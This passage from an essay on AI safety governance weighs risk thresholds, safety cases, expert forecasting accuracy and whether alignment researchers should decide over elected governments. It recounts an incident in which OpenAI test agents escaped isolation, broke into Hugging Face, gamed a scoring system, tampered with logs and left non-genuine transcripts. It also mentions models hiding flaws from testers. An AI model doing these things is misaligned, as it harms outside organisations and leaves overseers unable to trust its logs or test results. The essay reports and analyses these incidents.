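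A company's choice of baseline also matters. Many developers now assess a model's marginal risk, but they measure it against different baselines, including their competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then rise without anyone noticing. If each new release adds a tenth to the existing risk, the total more than doubles after eight releases, even though every developer can truthfully say that it added little.

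A safety case combines several of these judgements into one argument. Suppose a company wants to let a model do research unattended for a month. The company's main claim might be that the chance of sabotage is acceptably low. It might support this by claiming that its monitoring software would catch an attempt, and its evidence might be that hired attackers tried 500 times to get past the monitor and failed every time.

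The word "acceptably" implies an unstated risk threshold. Treating 500 attempts as enough carries an inductive risk, because the true success rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence. Someone also chose which dangers the safety case covers, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that a safety case cannot rule out unknown dangers and may create a false sense of safety. Currently, the developer usually makes these judgements.

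### Should politicians set the limit and experts report the findings?

Politicians could set the threshold and experts could report whether a model meets it, as some statutes on other dangers provide. Elected officials would then decide the questions about B, L and who may bear the risk without having to read test records. This is close to the division of labour that Jeffrey wanted.

However, a numerical limit alone doesn't settle how to treat uncertainty. Say the legislature sets a limit of 1%. The experts' best estimate is 0.3%, but they think anything from 0.1% to 3% is plausible. The company may release the model if the law refers to the best estimate, but must wait if it refers to the top of the range. If politicians don't specify which, they leave the experts to decide whether a mistaken release is worse than a mistaken delay, which is the kind of judgement the arrangement was supposed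 to reserve for politicians. They would need to set the burden of proof along with the limit, and say what happens when nobody can tell whether a model meets it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes some way towards this by requiring a safety margin for uncertainty, which companies' thresholds often lack, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

A fixed limit also fixes the ratio of benefit to loss (B/L), although both vary. A limit of 1% is right only when the loss would be 100 times the benefit. During a wave of attacks on hospitals, a model that repairs their software might justify a higher limit. Politicians could set different limits for different kinds of harm and accept that some individual decisions will be wrong. That may be a reasonable trade-off for rules that companies cannot bend to suit each release.

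It is harder to stop experts from building their own threshold into the estimate. An adviser who believes p is 0.8%, but thinks a 1% limit is reckless, could report 1.2%. One who is impatient to release could understate p. Douglas concluded in her dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, that risk assessment cannot claim to be value-free and that the regulatory process must change to allow for this. For AI, one such change would be to make testers publish their doubtful cases and show how classifying those cases differently changes the estimate. Officials would then see both 0.3% and 3%, and could ask other experts to read the 27 records that account for the difference. Officials could check a few decisive choices this way, but not the thousands of small ones in any large evaluation.

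Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds only inform these decisions, not determine them, until risk estimates become more reliable. A legislature that followed this advice could still rule out cases where the risk was clearly above the limit. When the plausible range included values on both sides of the limit, as a range of 0.1% to 3% does, the legislature would need to specify who has discretion to decide.

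## Do alignment researchers judge the risks better than other people?

The usual argument for letting alignment researchers make safety decisions is that they would judge the risks best, because they study AI failures full time while a minister reads summaries. But judging the risks takes several skills. A researcher may be very good at finding faults in an existing model, only fair at predicting what next year's models can do, and no better than a well-informed outsider at estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The evidence differs for each skill, so it matters which one a decision requires.

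### When to trust an expert's judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which people, including professionals, judged badly. Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, who judge well under pressure and often can't say how. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they mostly agreed. They set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

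Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests turn positive, because infections have early signs and the nurses have seen many sick babies. Experts who forecast political events years ahead do not meet the conditions, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that they were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. People can feel just as sure of a bad intuition as of a good one, so an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right.

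A person can also be more skilled at some parts of a job than others. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An alignment researcher might likewise be good at finding flaws in a model's safeguards and bad at telling whether the model is deceiving her.

Researchers have little need for the intuition Kahneman and Klein wrote about when they can run a decisive experiment, but safety decisions seldom allow one. Someone usually has to judge, before the evidence is complete, whether an ambiguous transcript shows sabotage or whether the team has tested for long enough.

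### Finding faults

Alignment researchers come closest to the nurses' position when they look for faults in AI systems. A tester who tries to get past a model's safeguards often learns within minutes whether the attempt worked, and can try thousands of variations. Specialists can find faults that legislators cannot, such as the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

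The feedback is lopsided, though, because a tester finds out at once when an attack works but doesn't find out about flaws she never thought to look for. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was often right about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he was infecting them. A developer that trains a model until it passes a safety test risks a similar mistake, since the model may only have learnt to pass the test. A model may also hide its flaws from testers, a problem nurses don't face when they examine babies.

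The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is evidence both for and against the experts' judgment. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. They found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

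Outside specialists then quickly reconstructed much of what had happened. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and concentrated on a single week of activity, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of METR's account. The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

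According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that its agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. Hiding the solutions would not stop an agent that is targeting the scoring software. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were not genuine. Transcripts are among a tester's main sources of evidence, so an expert who takes them at face value can be fooled by the system she is studying.

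At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests, with some of the break-ins dating back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, 2026). The company had misconfigured the tests, so exercises meant to stay in an artificial environment reached real systems.

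Technical teams at two leading companies misjudged how safe their own safety tests were, a question within their field, and getting it wrong harmed outsiders who had no say in it. The staff who set up these tests may have been security engineers more than alignment researchers, and there is no reason to think politicians would have set them up better.

Studying more incidents could eventually give alignment researchers more of the feedback they need to develop reliable judgement. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers in charge.

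### What the tests cannot establish

Testers are fairly open about the limits of their results. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged doubts about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and at least one model had reached that limit by May 2026. People can disagree about what even a reliable measurement means, and METR (2025) acknowledged that experts still disagreed significantly about the implications of measurements of AI's research ability.

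A test can also measure the wrong thing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a commercial tool that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they suspect sepsis. The essay also mentions an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved bizarrely in long conversations because its developers had apparently not expected any. Competent people missed both faults, even though they seem obvious in hindsight.

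### Predicting what models will be able to do

People who forecast next year's benchmark scores soon learn how far off they were, so experts can in principle become good at it. So far, most experts have repeatedly underestimated the scores.

The largest early test was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were experts on AI and other global dangers, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. Participants could earn money for persuading others as well as for accuracy, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. By September 2025, the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions.

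Four of these concerned AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
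| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, experts had given what happened a 24.6% probability and superforecasters 9.7%. Knowing the field helped, although both groups were badly surprised. Over all 38 questions, however, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than formulas that assumed that nothing would change or that the existing trend would continue, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a reason to prefer a panel's estimate to a single safety officer's.

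The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel shows the same tendency as that tournament. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. One reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems, of which the model solved five, so this result alone is weak evidence.

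In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel predicted METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The best model then stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The superforecasters had come to expect slightly faster progress than the experts. They predicted that models would reach an eight-hour horizon in 2028, and the experts predicted it by 2030.

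It is unclear how much of this applies to alignment researchers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier report from the same panel, counts 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. It has no separate category for alignment researchers, who may expect faster progress than economists do. Until someone scores their forecasts separately, it would be unwise for a safety plan to depend on their knowing when a dangerous capability will arrive. Frequent testing of models is better protection against surprises.

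### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

No AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe, so nobody has learnt from experience which signs come before one. Kahneman and Klein argue that expert intuition is reliable only when a field has regular patterns and experts have had the chance to learn them. Neither condition holds here, and experts' estimates of the risk vary enormously.

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-term risk.

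The institute then tried to find out why the two camps disagreed. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Decision-makers using a 1% risk threshold would stop a project if they accepted the worried group's estimate and let it go ahead if they accepted the sceptics'.

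*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), a journal paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that both sides could summarise the opposing arguments well. Both also put the chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90%. Most of the gap between their risk estimates came from deeper assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Answering one of the most informative questions they found would close the gap by only about 5% on average. However, the sceptics put the chance of AI doing severe damage to humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, not far from the worried group's 40%.

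The study traced much of the disagreement to four issues: how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Alignment researchers study the second issue and know a good deal about the first. But their training does not make them authorities on how populations survive disasters or how governments behave in emergencies. Epidemiologists, soldiers and former ministers may know more about these subjects. A group made up only of machine learning researchers would lack some of the expertise needed to estimate the overall risk, even if every member were excellent at alignment.

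The panel's 2026 estimates also depend heavily on assumptions about how fast AI will progress. Between 19 May and 10 June, it considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate of the chance of this by 2100 as 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Respondents agreed more about smaller disasters. Experts gave a 62% chance, superforecasters 70% and the public 35% that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050.

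Wording can shift such numbers greatly. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in...") instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million, as a commenter on the institute's announcement noted. An institute employee replied that experts were probably less susceptible because most had thought about the subject before, but nobody had tested this. Reports of the results can mislead too. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that panellists had predicted what share of their colleagues would choose each scenario for AI progress, but the institute had reported those shares as probabilities. The institute later corrected the wording.

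Some critics think AI risk should not be expressed as a single probability. CSET compares it to a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three hidden sides. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. CSET suggests reporting both figures, the first as the "belief" and the second as the "plausibility", because the gap between them shows how much is unknown. An official given only one figure could not tell whether it came from evidence or a guess.

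Narayanan and Kapoor have a broader doubt about forecasting. They argue that a forecasting question needs an outcome someone can score, so the people who write it tend to define it narrowly and lose what made it important. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, people gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor put no probabilities on their own predictions. They think governments should work on reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, and they warn that drastic measures to prevent a loss of control could make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

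These doubts apply to a risk estimate of 0.12% as much as to one of 20%. A company that goes ahead with a risky training run is relying on some such estimate, whether or not anyone writes it down. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, not development. The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for that view because the agents did the damage during their developer's own tests.

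### Interests and selection

Whether to trust researchers' judgment depends on their incentives as well as their skill. Researchers at AI companies may earn high salaries and own shares, and a researcher with much of her savings in her employer has a reason to find its next model acceptable. She may not notice this influence. OpenAI's old exit agreements show that a company can also use employees' shares directly to discourage criticism.

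Belief in a mission can bias researchers in either direction. Someone who has built a career on the dangers of AI has reasons to keep believing in them. A commenter on the 2023 study remarked that if the worried researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. Inside a company, the same sense of mission can lead researchers to favour going faster, because those who think their employer is the most careful AI company may conclude that the world is safer if their employer stays ahead.

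The field also selects for people who were worried to begin with. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts but 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger. More than half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The worried group in the 2023 study came through referrals from that movement and from staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Agreement among such people is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

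But selection does not show that alignment researchers are wrong, because some may have joined the field after the evidence persuaded them. The sceptics also have their own habits of thought. The superforecasters assumed that the world changes slowly, which may be one reason they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

Critics also charge that warnings about AI serve the companies already in the lead. Large companies can afford to comply with safety rules more easily than new ones can, and calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. But a warning that profits a company may still be true, and the charge fits executives and lobbyists better than individual researchers, many of whom work outside the companies. It also fits some rules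 badly, such as California's SB 53, whose burden falls mostly on the leading companies.

A claim about risk deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. A researcher is more credible when she says her employer's model is too dangerous to release than when she says it is safe. By this standard, the AI company employees who asked the US government to help pace automated development are worth listening to. But it is not always clear what serves a company's interests. For example, Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay.

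### Company, institute and government researchers

Company researchers see the most. They can examine unreleased models and internal records every day, but they also have the most money at stake.

Researchers at independent institutes have no shares to protect, and METR took no payment for its work on the Hugging Face case. But these researchers need a company's permission to investigate, and the terms vary. In the Hugging Face case, METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the cases METR had marked, according to the statement reproduced by beSpacific. Anthropic's later redactions went much further. Critics of the OpenAI investigation complained that the company had set restrictive terms and then taken credit for letting outsiders in. An institute that publishes damaging findings also risks not being invited back, and its donors may favour people who share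 their worries about AI.

Government testers, such as those at CAISI and UK AISI, don't depend on shares or donations, but they answer to political superiors, who may prefer a particular result. Few people can do this work, so the same people work with both governments and AI companies. Paul Christiano, for example, has served the US government and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. A government that hires such people gains their skill at finding faults, but it also takes on many of the assumptions behind their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

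## If experts know more, does that give them the right to decide?

Even if alignment researchers judged every part of the risk better than anyone else, including the chance of a catastrophe, they might not have the right to make safety decisions for everybody. Philosophers call such a right legitimacy, and have argued since Plato about whether knowledge can give someone that right. Plato thought it could, and wanted philosophers to rule. The modern name for rule by those who know most is epistocracy.

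### The argument for rule by those who know most

The philosopher David Estlund sets out the argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), though he rejects it. Its first premise is that some political decisions are better than others by a standard that doesn't depend on who made them. For example, recklessly releasing a dangerous model is a bad decision even if a parliament votes for it unanimously. The second premise is that relatively few people know this standard better than the rest. The conclusion is that those people should have authority over everyone else.

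Most people accept that some decisions are better than others, and anyone who denies it has no grounds to object when a legislature ignores the evidence. The claim that a few people know better is easier to dispute. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a crowd of mediocre judges can outperform a good one. If 10,001 people each have a 51% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 49% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Errors also don't cancel out when people share them, perhaps because they all read the same headline. Most voters would be guessing about whether a model was concealing its goals, so Condorcet's result gives little reason to trust them over specialists on that question. It also does little to support an expert panel if the members trained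 together and learned to worry about the same things.

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, made the best-known modern case for epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016). He asks readers to imagine a jury that ignores the evidence, can't understand it, or convicts the defendant out of dislike. Enforcing its verdict, he argues, would wrong the defendant. His competence principle extends this reasoning to government. Under the principle, a state is presumed to act unjustly if it takes away people's lives, liberty or property, or seriously harms their prospects, because of a decision made incompetently, in bad faith, or by an incompetent body.

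Decisions about frontier models seem to fall under this principle, because they impose serious risks on people who can't opt out. A minister who approved a release without understanding the test results, or a chief executive who ignored them, would be like a juror who slept through the trial. A researcher who passed a model to raise the value of her shares would be acting in bad faith, even if she understood the model well.

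But the competence principle only disqualifies people. If a jury was incompetent, an appeal court should quash its verdict, but that doesn't entitle the best-informed person in the courtroom to pass sentence. Brennan accepts this, and bases his argument for epistocracy on which system would produce better results. One arrangement he considers is a council of people who have passed a demanding test, which can veto laws but not make them. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a panel of alignment researchers that could block a release but not order one.

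### Estlund's objection

Estlund grants that some people know better, but denies that this gives them authority. A doctor may be right that her neighbour should stop drinking, but she still has no right to pour away his whisky.

Estlund argues that authority needs a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view among the people under it. Views that are too unreasonable don't count as qualified. Critics object that this only shifts the disagreement to who counts as qualified, and Estlund leaves much of that question open.

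A qualified person could probably refuse to be ruled by alignment researchers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the worried specialists and the sceptics still disagreed widely about the chance of a catastrophe after weeks of discussion. A citizen who sided with the sceptics would be neither ignorant nor irrational, and could reasonably object to giving the other camp power over her. Estlund also warns that an educated group may share unidentified biases that outweigh the benefits of its education. This is a concern for alignment research because many people entered the field through the same movement.

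Brennan thinks democracy fails Estlund's test too, because someone whom an ignorant majority is about to harm can also reasonably reject its authority. Estlund argues that epistocracy's supporters have more to justify, because epistocracy requires people to accept that somebody else is a better judge, and equal votes don't. They mainly disagree about how much this difference should count when the majority's mistake could kill people. Estlund doesn't think fairness is enough either, since a coin toss would be fair. He defends democracy as a procedure that qualified people can accept and that tends to do better than chance.

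Estlund also allows that authority can arise without consent. In one of his examples, a flight attendant tells a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. It would be wrong for the passenger to refuse to take orders, so in his view refusing doesn't free the passenger from the duty to obey. A researcher who finds a model copying itself out of the laboratory has similar authority to tell a technician to cut the power. But this kind of authority lasts only as long as the emergency, and it doesn't entitle the flight attendant to set the airline's safety policy afterward.

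### Dahl on nuclear weapons

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked nearly the same question about nuclear strategy. He called rule by experts "guardianship", and saw nuclear strategy as a hard test for democracy because it was complex, much of it was secret, and mistakes could be catastrophic. He concluded that Americans had never really controlled decisions about nuclear weapons, and had in effect left them to a small group of leaders and specialists.

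Dahl argued that besides technical knowledge, guardians would need to understand which ends are worth pursuing and reliably put those ends before their own interests. A physicist can calculate what a warhead would do to a city, but physics can't settle whether a government may threaten civilians to prevent a war. Technical knowledge is also narrow. Someone who designs warheads may know little about how a frightened foreign leader would behave in a crisis.

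Much of this applies to AI too. Skill at detecting deception in a model doesn't make someone an authority on how much danger to accept in order to stay ahead of China. Researchers who own shares in their employer may also find it hard to put the public's interests first.

Dahl distinguished between delegating authority and giving it up. A patient who takes a surgeon's advice can still get another opinion or leave. Citizens likewise delegate when they set the terms of an expert body's power and can take that power back. If they can't, they have given up their authority, even if the constitution still grants it to them.

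An elected president can therefore be a guardian too. If he decides in secret, on advice that neither Congress nor the public can examine, citizens have little control over the decision even though they elected him. Moving decisions about AI from a company boardroom to a government office would not by itself make them democratic. Citizens also start with less control over AI than they had over nuclear weapons, because private companies own the models.

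### Citizens choose the aims, experts choose the means

The philosopher Thomas Christiano (not Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher) tried to keep citizens in control without requiring them to master technical subjects. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), he proposed that citizens choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, while politicians, officials and experts work out the means. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which the public sets values and priorities and experts find technically feasible ways to carry them out.

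Experts can let their own aims influence the choice of means, just as testers' values can affect how they classify doubtful transcripts. In "Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens" (2012), Christiano relied partly on experts checking one another, and partly on people who understand enough of a field to question it and explain it to others. He would also let politicians base policy on any theory that a respectable share of the relevant experts accepted, but not on one that the experts rejected.

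The filter works well for vaccines because the experts largely agree. Informed estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from 0.12% to 20%, so the filter would exclude very little there, and a politician could find a respectable expert to support almost any policy.

Public aims may also be too vague to guide anyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, in which about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. That aim doesn't settle whether a company may let a model run experiments unattended for a month, and whoever decides that is partly deciding what "human control" means.

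### Power that people cannot contest

Republican philosophers (the name has nothing to do with the US party) worry less about who chooses the aims than about who has unchecked power over others. Philip Pettit, the best known of them, holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master is unfree in this sense. By the same reasoning, a laboratory of wise and well-meaning researchers would dominate the public if nobody outside it could challenge its decisions.

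In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) turns Pettit's idea into a test of whether the people affected by a decision can challenge, review and override it. One example is COMPAS, which some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Defendants can't inspect its method or contest its inputs, and have to rely on an ordinary appeal. Forcing the owner to publish the method would help, because a statistician could check it. Rost argues that publication would do less for frontier models, since some can recognise a test and change their behaviour during it. People can't contest a decision effectively if nobody on their side can evaluate the system it concerns.

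The philosopher Shannon Vallor defended a similar principle before a US Senate committee. *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor* (2023) says that free peoples cannot justifiably be subjected to powers that determine their basic liberties if they have no say over those powers. Vallor distrusted companies that offered to protect the public from future AI dangers if governments left them alone, and compared their offer to the promises of unaccountable monarchs. She told the senators that the problem was political, not technical.

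Vallor is persuasive about authority but too quick to set the technical problem aside. Her examples were mostly harms such as false arrests and biased decisions, whose causes researchers understand fairly well. Researchers don't yet have a reliable way to show that a model more capable than its testers is safe, and giving the public a say won't provide one.

### When the experts say no and the government says yes

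Suppose a legislature has set a 1% limit on the chance that a release causes severe harm. The government's own testers estimate the chance at 5% for a new model, and outside specialists agree. The head of government orders the company to release it anyway, because a rival country is about to release a similar model.

The objection to his order depends on his reasons. If he accepts the 5% estimate but thinks falling behind would be worse, he is weighing one harm against another, which Dahl and Christiano would leave to politics. But the legislature has already made that judgement by setting the limit at 1%. He should publicly ask it to change the limit, so that voters can see what risk he wants to accept for them. If he simply prefers to believe that the risk is 0.1%, he is overriding a finding rather than making a value judgement, and both Brennan's principle and Christiano's filter count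 against the order.

It still doesn't follow that the testers may decide. They can publish their estimate if the law allows, refuse to sign a certificate they believe is false, or resign. A court or the legislature could suspend the order. But if the testers secretly disabled the model, they would be using a power that nobody had given them and nobody could contest. Estlund argues in "On Following Orders in an Unjust War" (2007) that soldiers can have a duty to obey even a mistaken order if it came from a suitable political process that honestly considered whether the war was just. A leader who refuses to look at the evidence doesn't meet that condition, so the testers may well be free to refuse to help him, though that is much less than a right to decide in his place.

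One argument for deferring to an elected government is that democracies can survive bad decisions, because voters can remove the people who made them and repair the damage. This argument is weakest when the stakes are highest, since some disasters can't be repaired. If a tester were nearly certain that a release would kill millions of people, many would forgive her for sabotaging it. But it would be unwise to design an institution that relies on her certainty, because mistaken people can feel just as certain.

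In the reverse case, the testers put the risk at 0.1%, well below the limit, and say the model could repair hospital software that criminals are attacking every day. Ministers forbid the release because they misunderstand the test results, and people will die because of the delay. If knowing more gave experts the right to decide, they could release the model despite the ban. Most people would reject that, probably including many who would have forgiven the saboteur.

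The reactions seem to differ because releasing a model exposes people to a new danger without their consent, while blocking it mostly leaves them as they were. The experts' knowledge can't explain the difference, since they know more in both cases. This difference between releasing and blocking supports letting experts delay a release temporarily, but not order one, and letting a court or legislature lift the delay. Even that power needs limits, because patients may die in hospitals left unprotected by the delay, and experts could turn a temporary block into a ban by renewing it every month.

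### Has anyone agreed to AGI?

These cases assume that companies should be allowed to build such models. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal challenge that assumption. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any cognitive function at least as well as the median human. They argue that building it is a choice, which a few companies are making for everyone. In their view, safety rules are necessary but not enough, because the public should first decide whether it wants AGI at all. They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can slow or stop a technology.

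Companies sometimes consult the public about how their models should behave, but Lazar and Pascal object that whoever runs a consultation also decides what it may cover. They also worry that if AGI were better than people at governing, there would be a strong temptation to let it set society's priorities as well as carry them out. The argument for epistocracy would then support rule by AGI rather than by alignment researchers.

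Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes part of this criticism. Asked on *60 Minutes* who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed letting the government block a model if independent testing showed unacceptable risks. The power would apply only to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and would include safeguards against political favouritism.

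In September Amodei said it had always been strange for a private company to build AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He feared a single government could abuse it as easily as a company. He was more open to "some kind of joint governance" by several democratically elected governments, but was unsure about handing it over to them.

Two months later, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic were said to favour letting superintelligent AI make some of humanity's decisions, and that executives elsewhere objected. Amodei denied holding this view. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that legitimacy should never give way to efficiency or security, even if autocracy did produce better decisions, which he doubted. He was writing about government by AI, but his argument applies equally to government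 by alignment researchers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that in February he had talked of wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. The two positions are compatible if accountable people choose which tasks to hand over and can take them back.

The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in his newsletter, Obsolete, that Amodei turns to democracy too late. Like Lazar and Pascal, Lovely thinks a legitimate process would begin with whether to build AGI, and he is sure that no public would choose to. He also points out that Amodei has said joint governance would take years to arrange, yet thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2027. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to governments having a say in its use.

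A column in the conservative outlet Townhall argues that technology should not be put to a vote. In its view, voters are fearful and can't foresee what an invention will become, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. Elections let people consent to power and remove it, the column argues, but they don't produce right answers. It adds that nobody should have elected Amodei or Altman, because they already answer to the market and to a government that regulates the effects of their products.

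The column is right to separate legitimacy from competence, as Estlund does. But markets respond to customers, and if a hacker uses a company's model to steal a hospital's records, the patients may never have bought anything from that company. The column also says that democracy should decide who holds power and how far it reaches. If AGI would give its owners as much power as Amodei expects, that principle leaves much of the decision to voters.

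### Whom the public trusts

Americans want stricter control of AI companies but doubt that their government will provide it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for the companies. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders, according to El Balad's *استطلاع*, an Egyptian news report.

Quinnipiac also asked how fast powerful AI should be developed. Of those polled, 47% wanted to slow it down and 30% wanted to pause it, in both cases to allow time for safety assessments, while 14% preferred the current pace and 5% wanted to go faster. More people chose a slowdown than a pause, so Lovely may be too sure that the public would reject AGI. But the question was about pace, and the answers El Balad lists don't include a permanent ban.

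CBS News (2026) found that two-thirds of Americans think government policy certainly or probably will not make sure that people use AI appropriately. YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults in May for the poll, which had a margin of error of 2.7 points. In the Associated Press poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few people thought either party was better on the issue.

Distrust of executives dates back to at least July 2023, when YouGov polled 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution about AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 82% didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, and that 56% supported a federal agency to do it while 14% did not.

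Rose mentions a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to deal with AI safeguards, but gives no percentages. Democrats and independents trusted the government less than Republicans did, which Rose thinks is probably because Republicans controlled Washington. Such answers may reflect opinions of the politicians in office as much as opinions of elected government in general, and could change after the next election.

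None of these polls included a question about whether alignment researchers should be able to overrule an elected government. People can want independent experts to write safety standards and still want politicians to make the final decision. Trust is also different from legitimacy. Axios cites a KPMG study from early 2023 in which 86% of people in China were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. People in China can't vote their government out, and some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise it.

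### People who cannot vote where the decision is made

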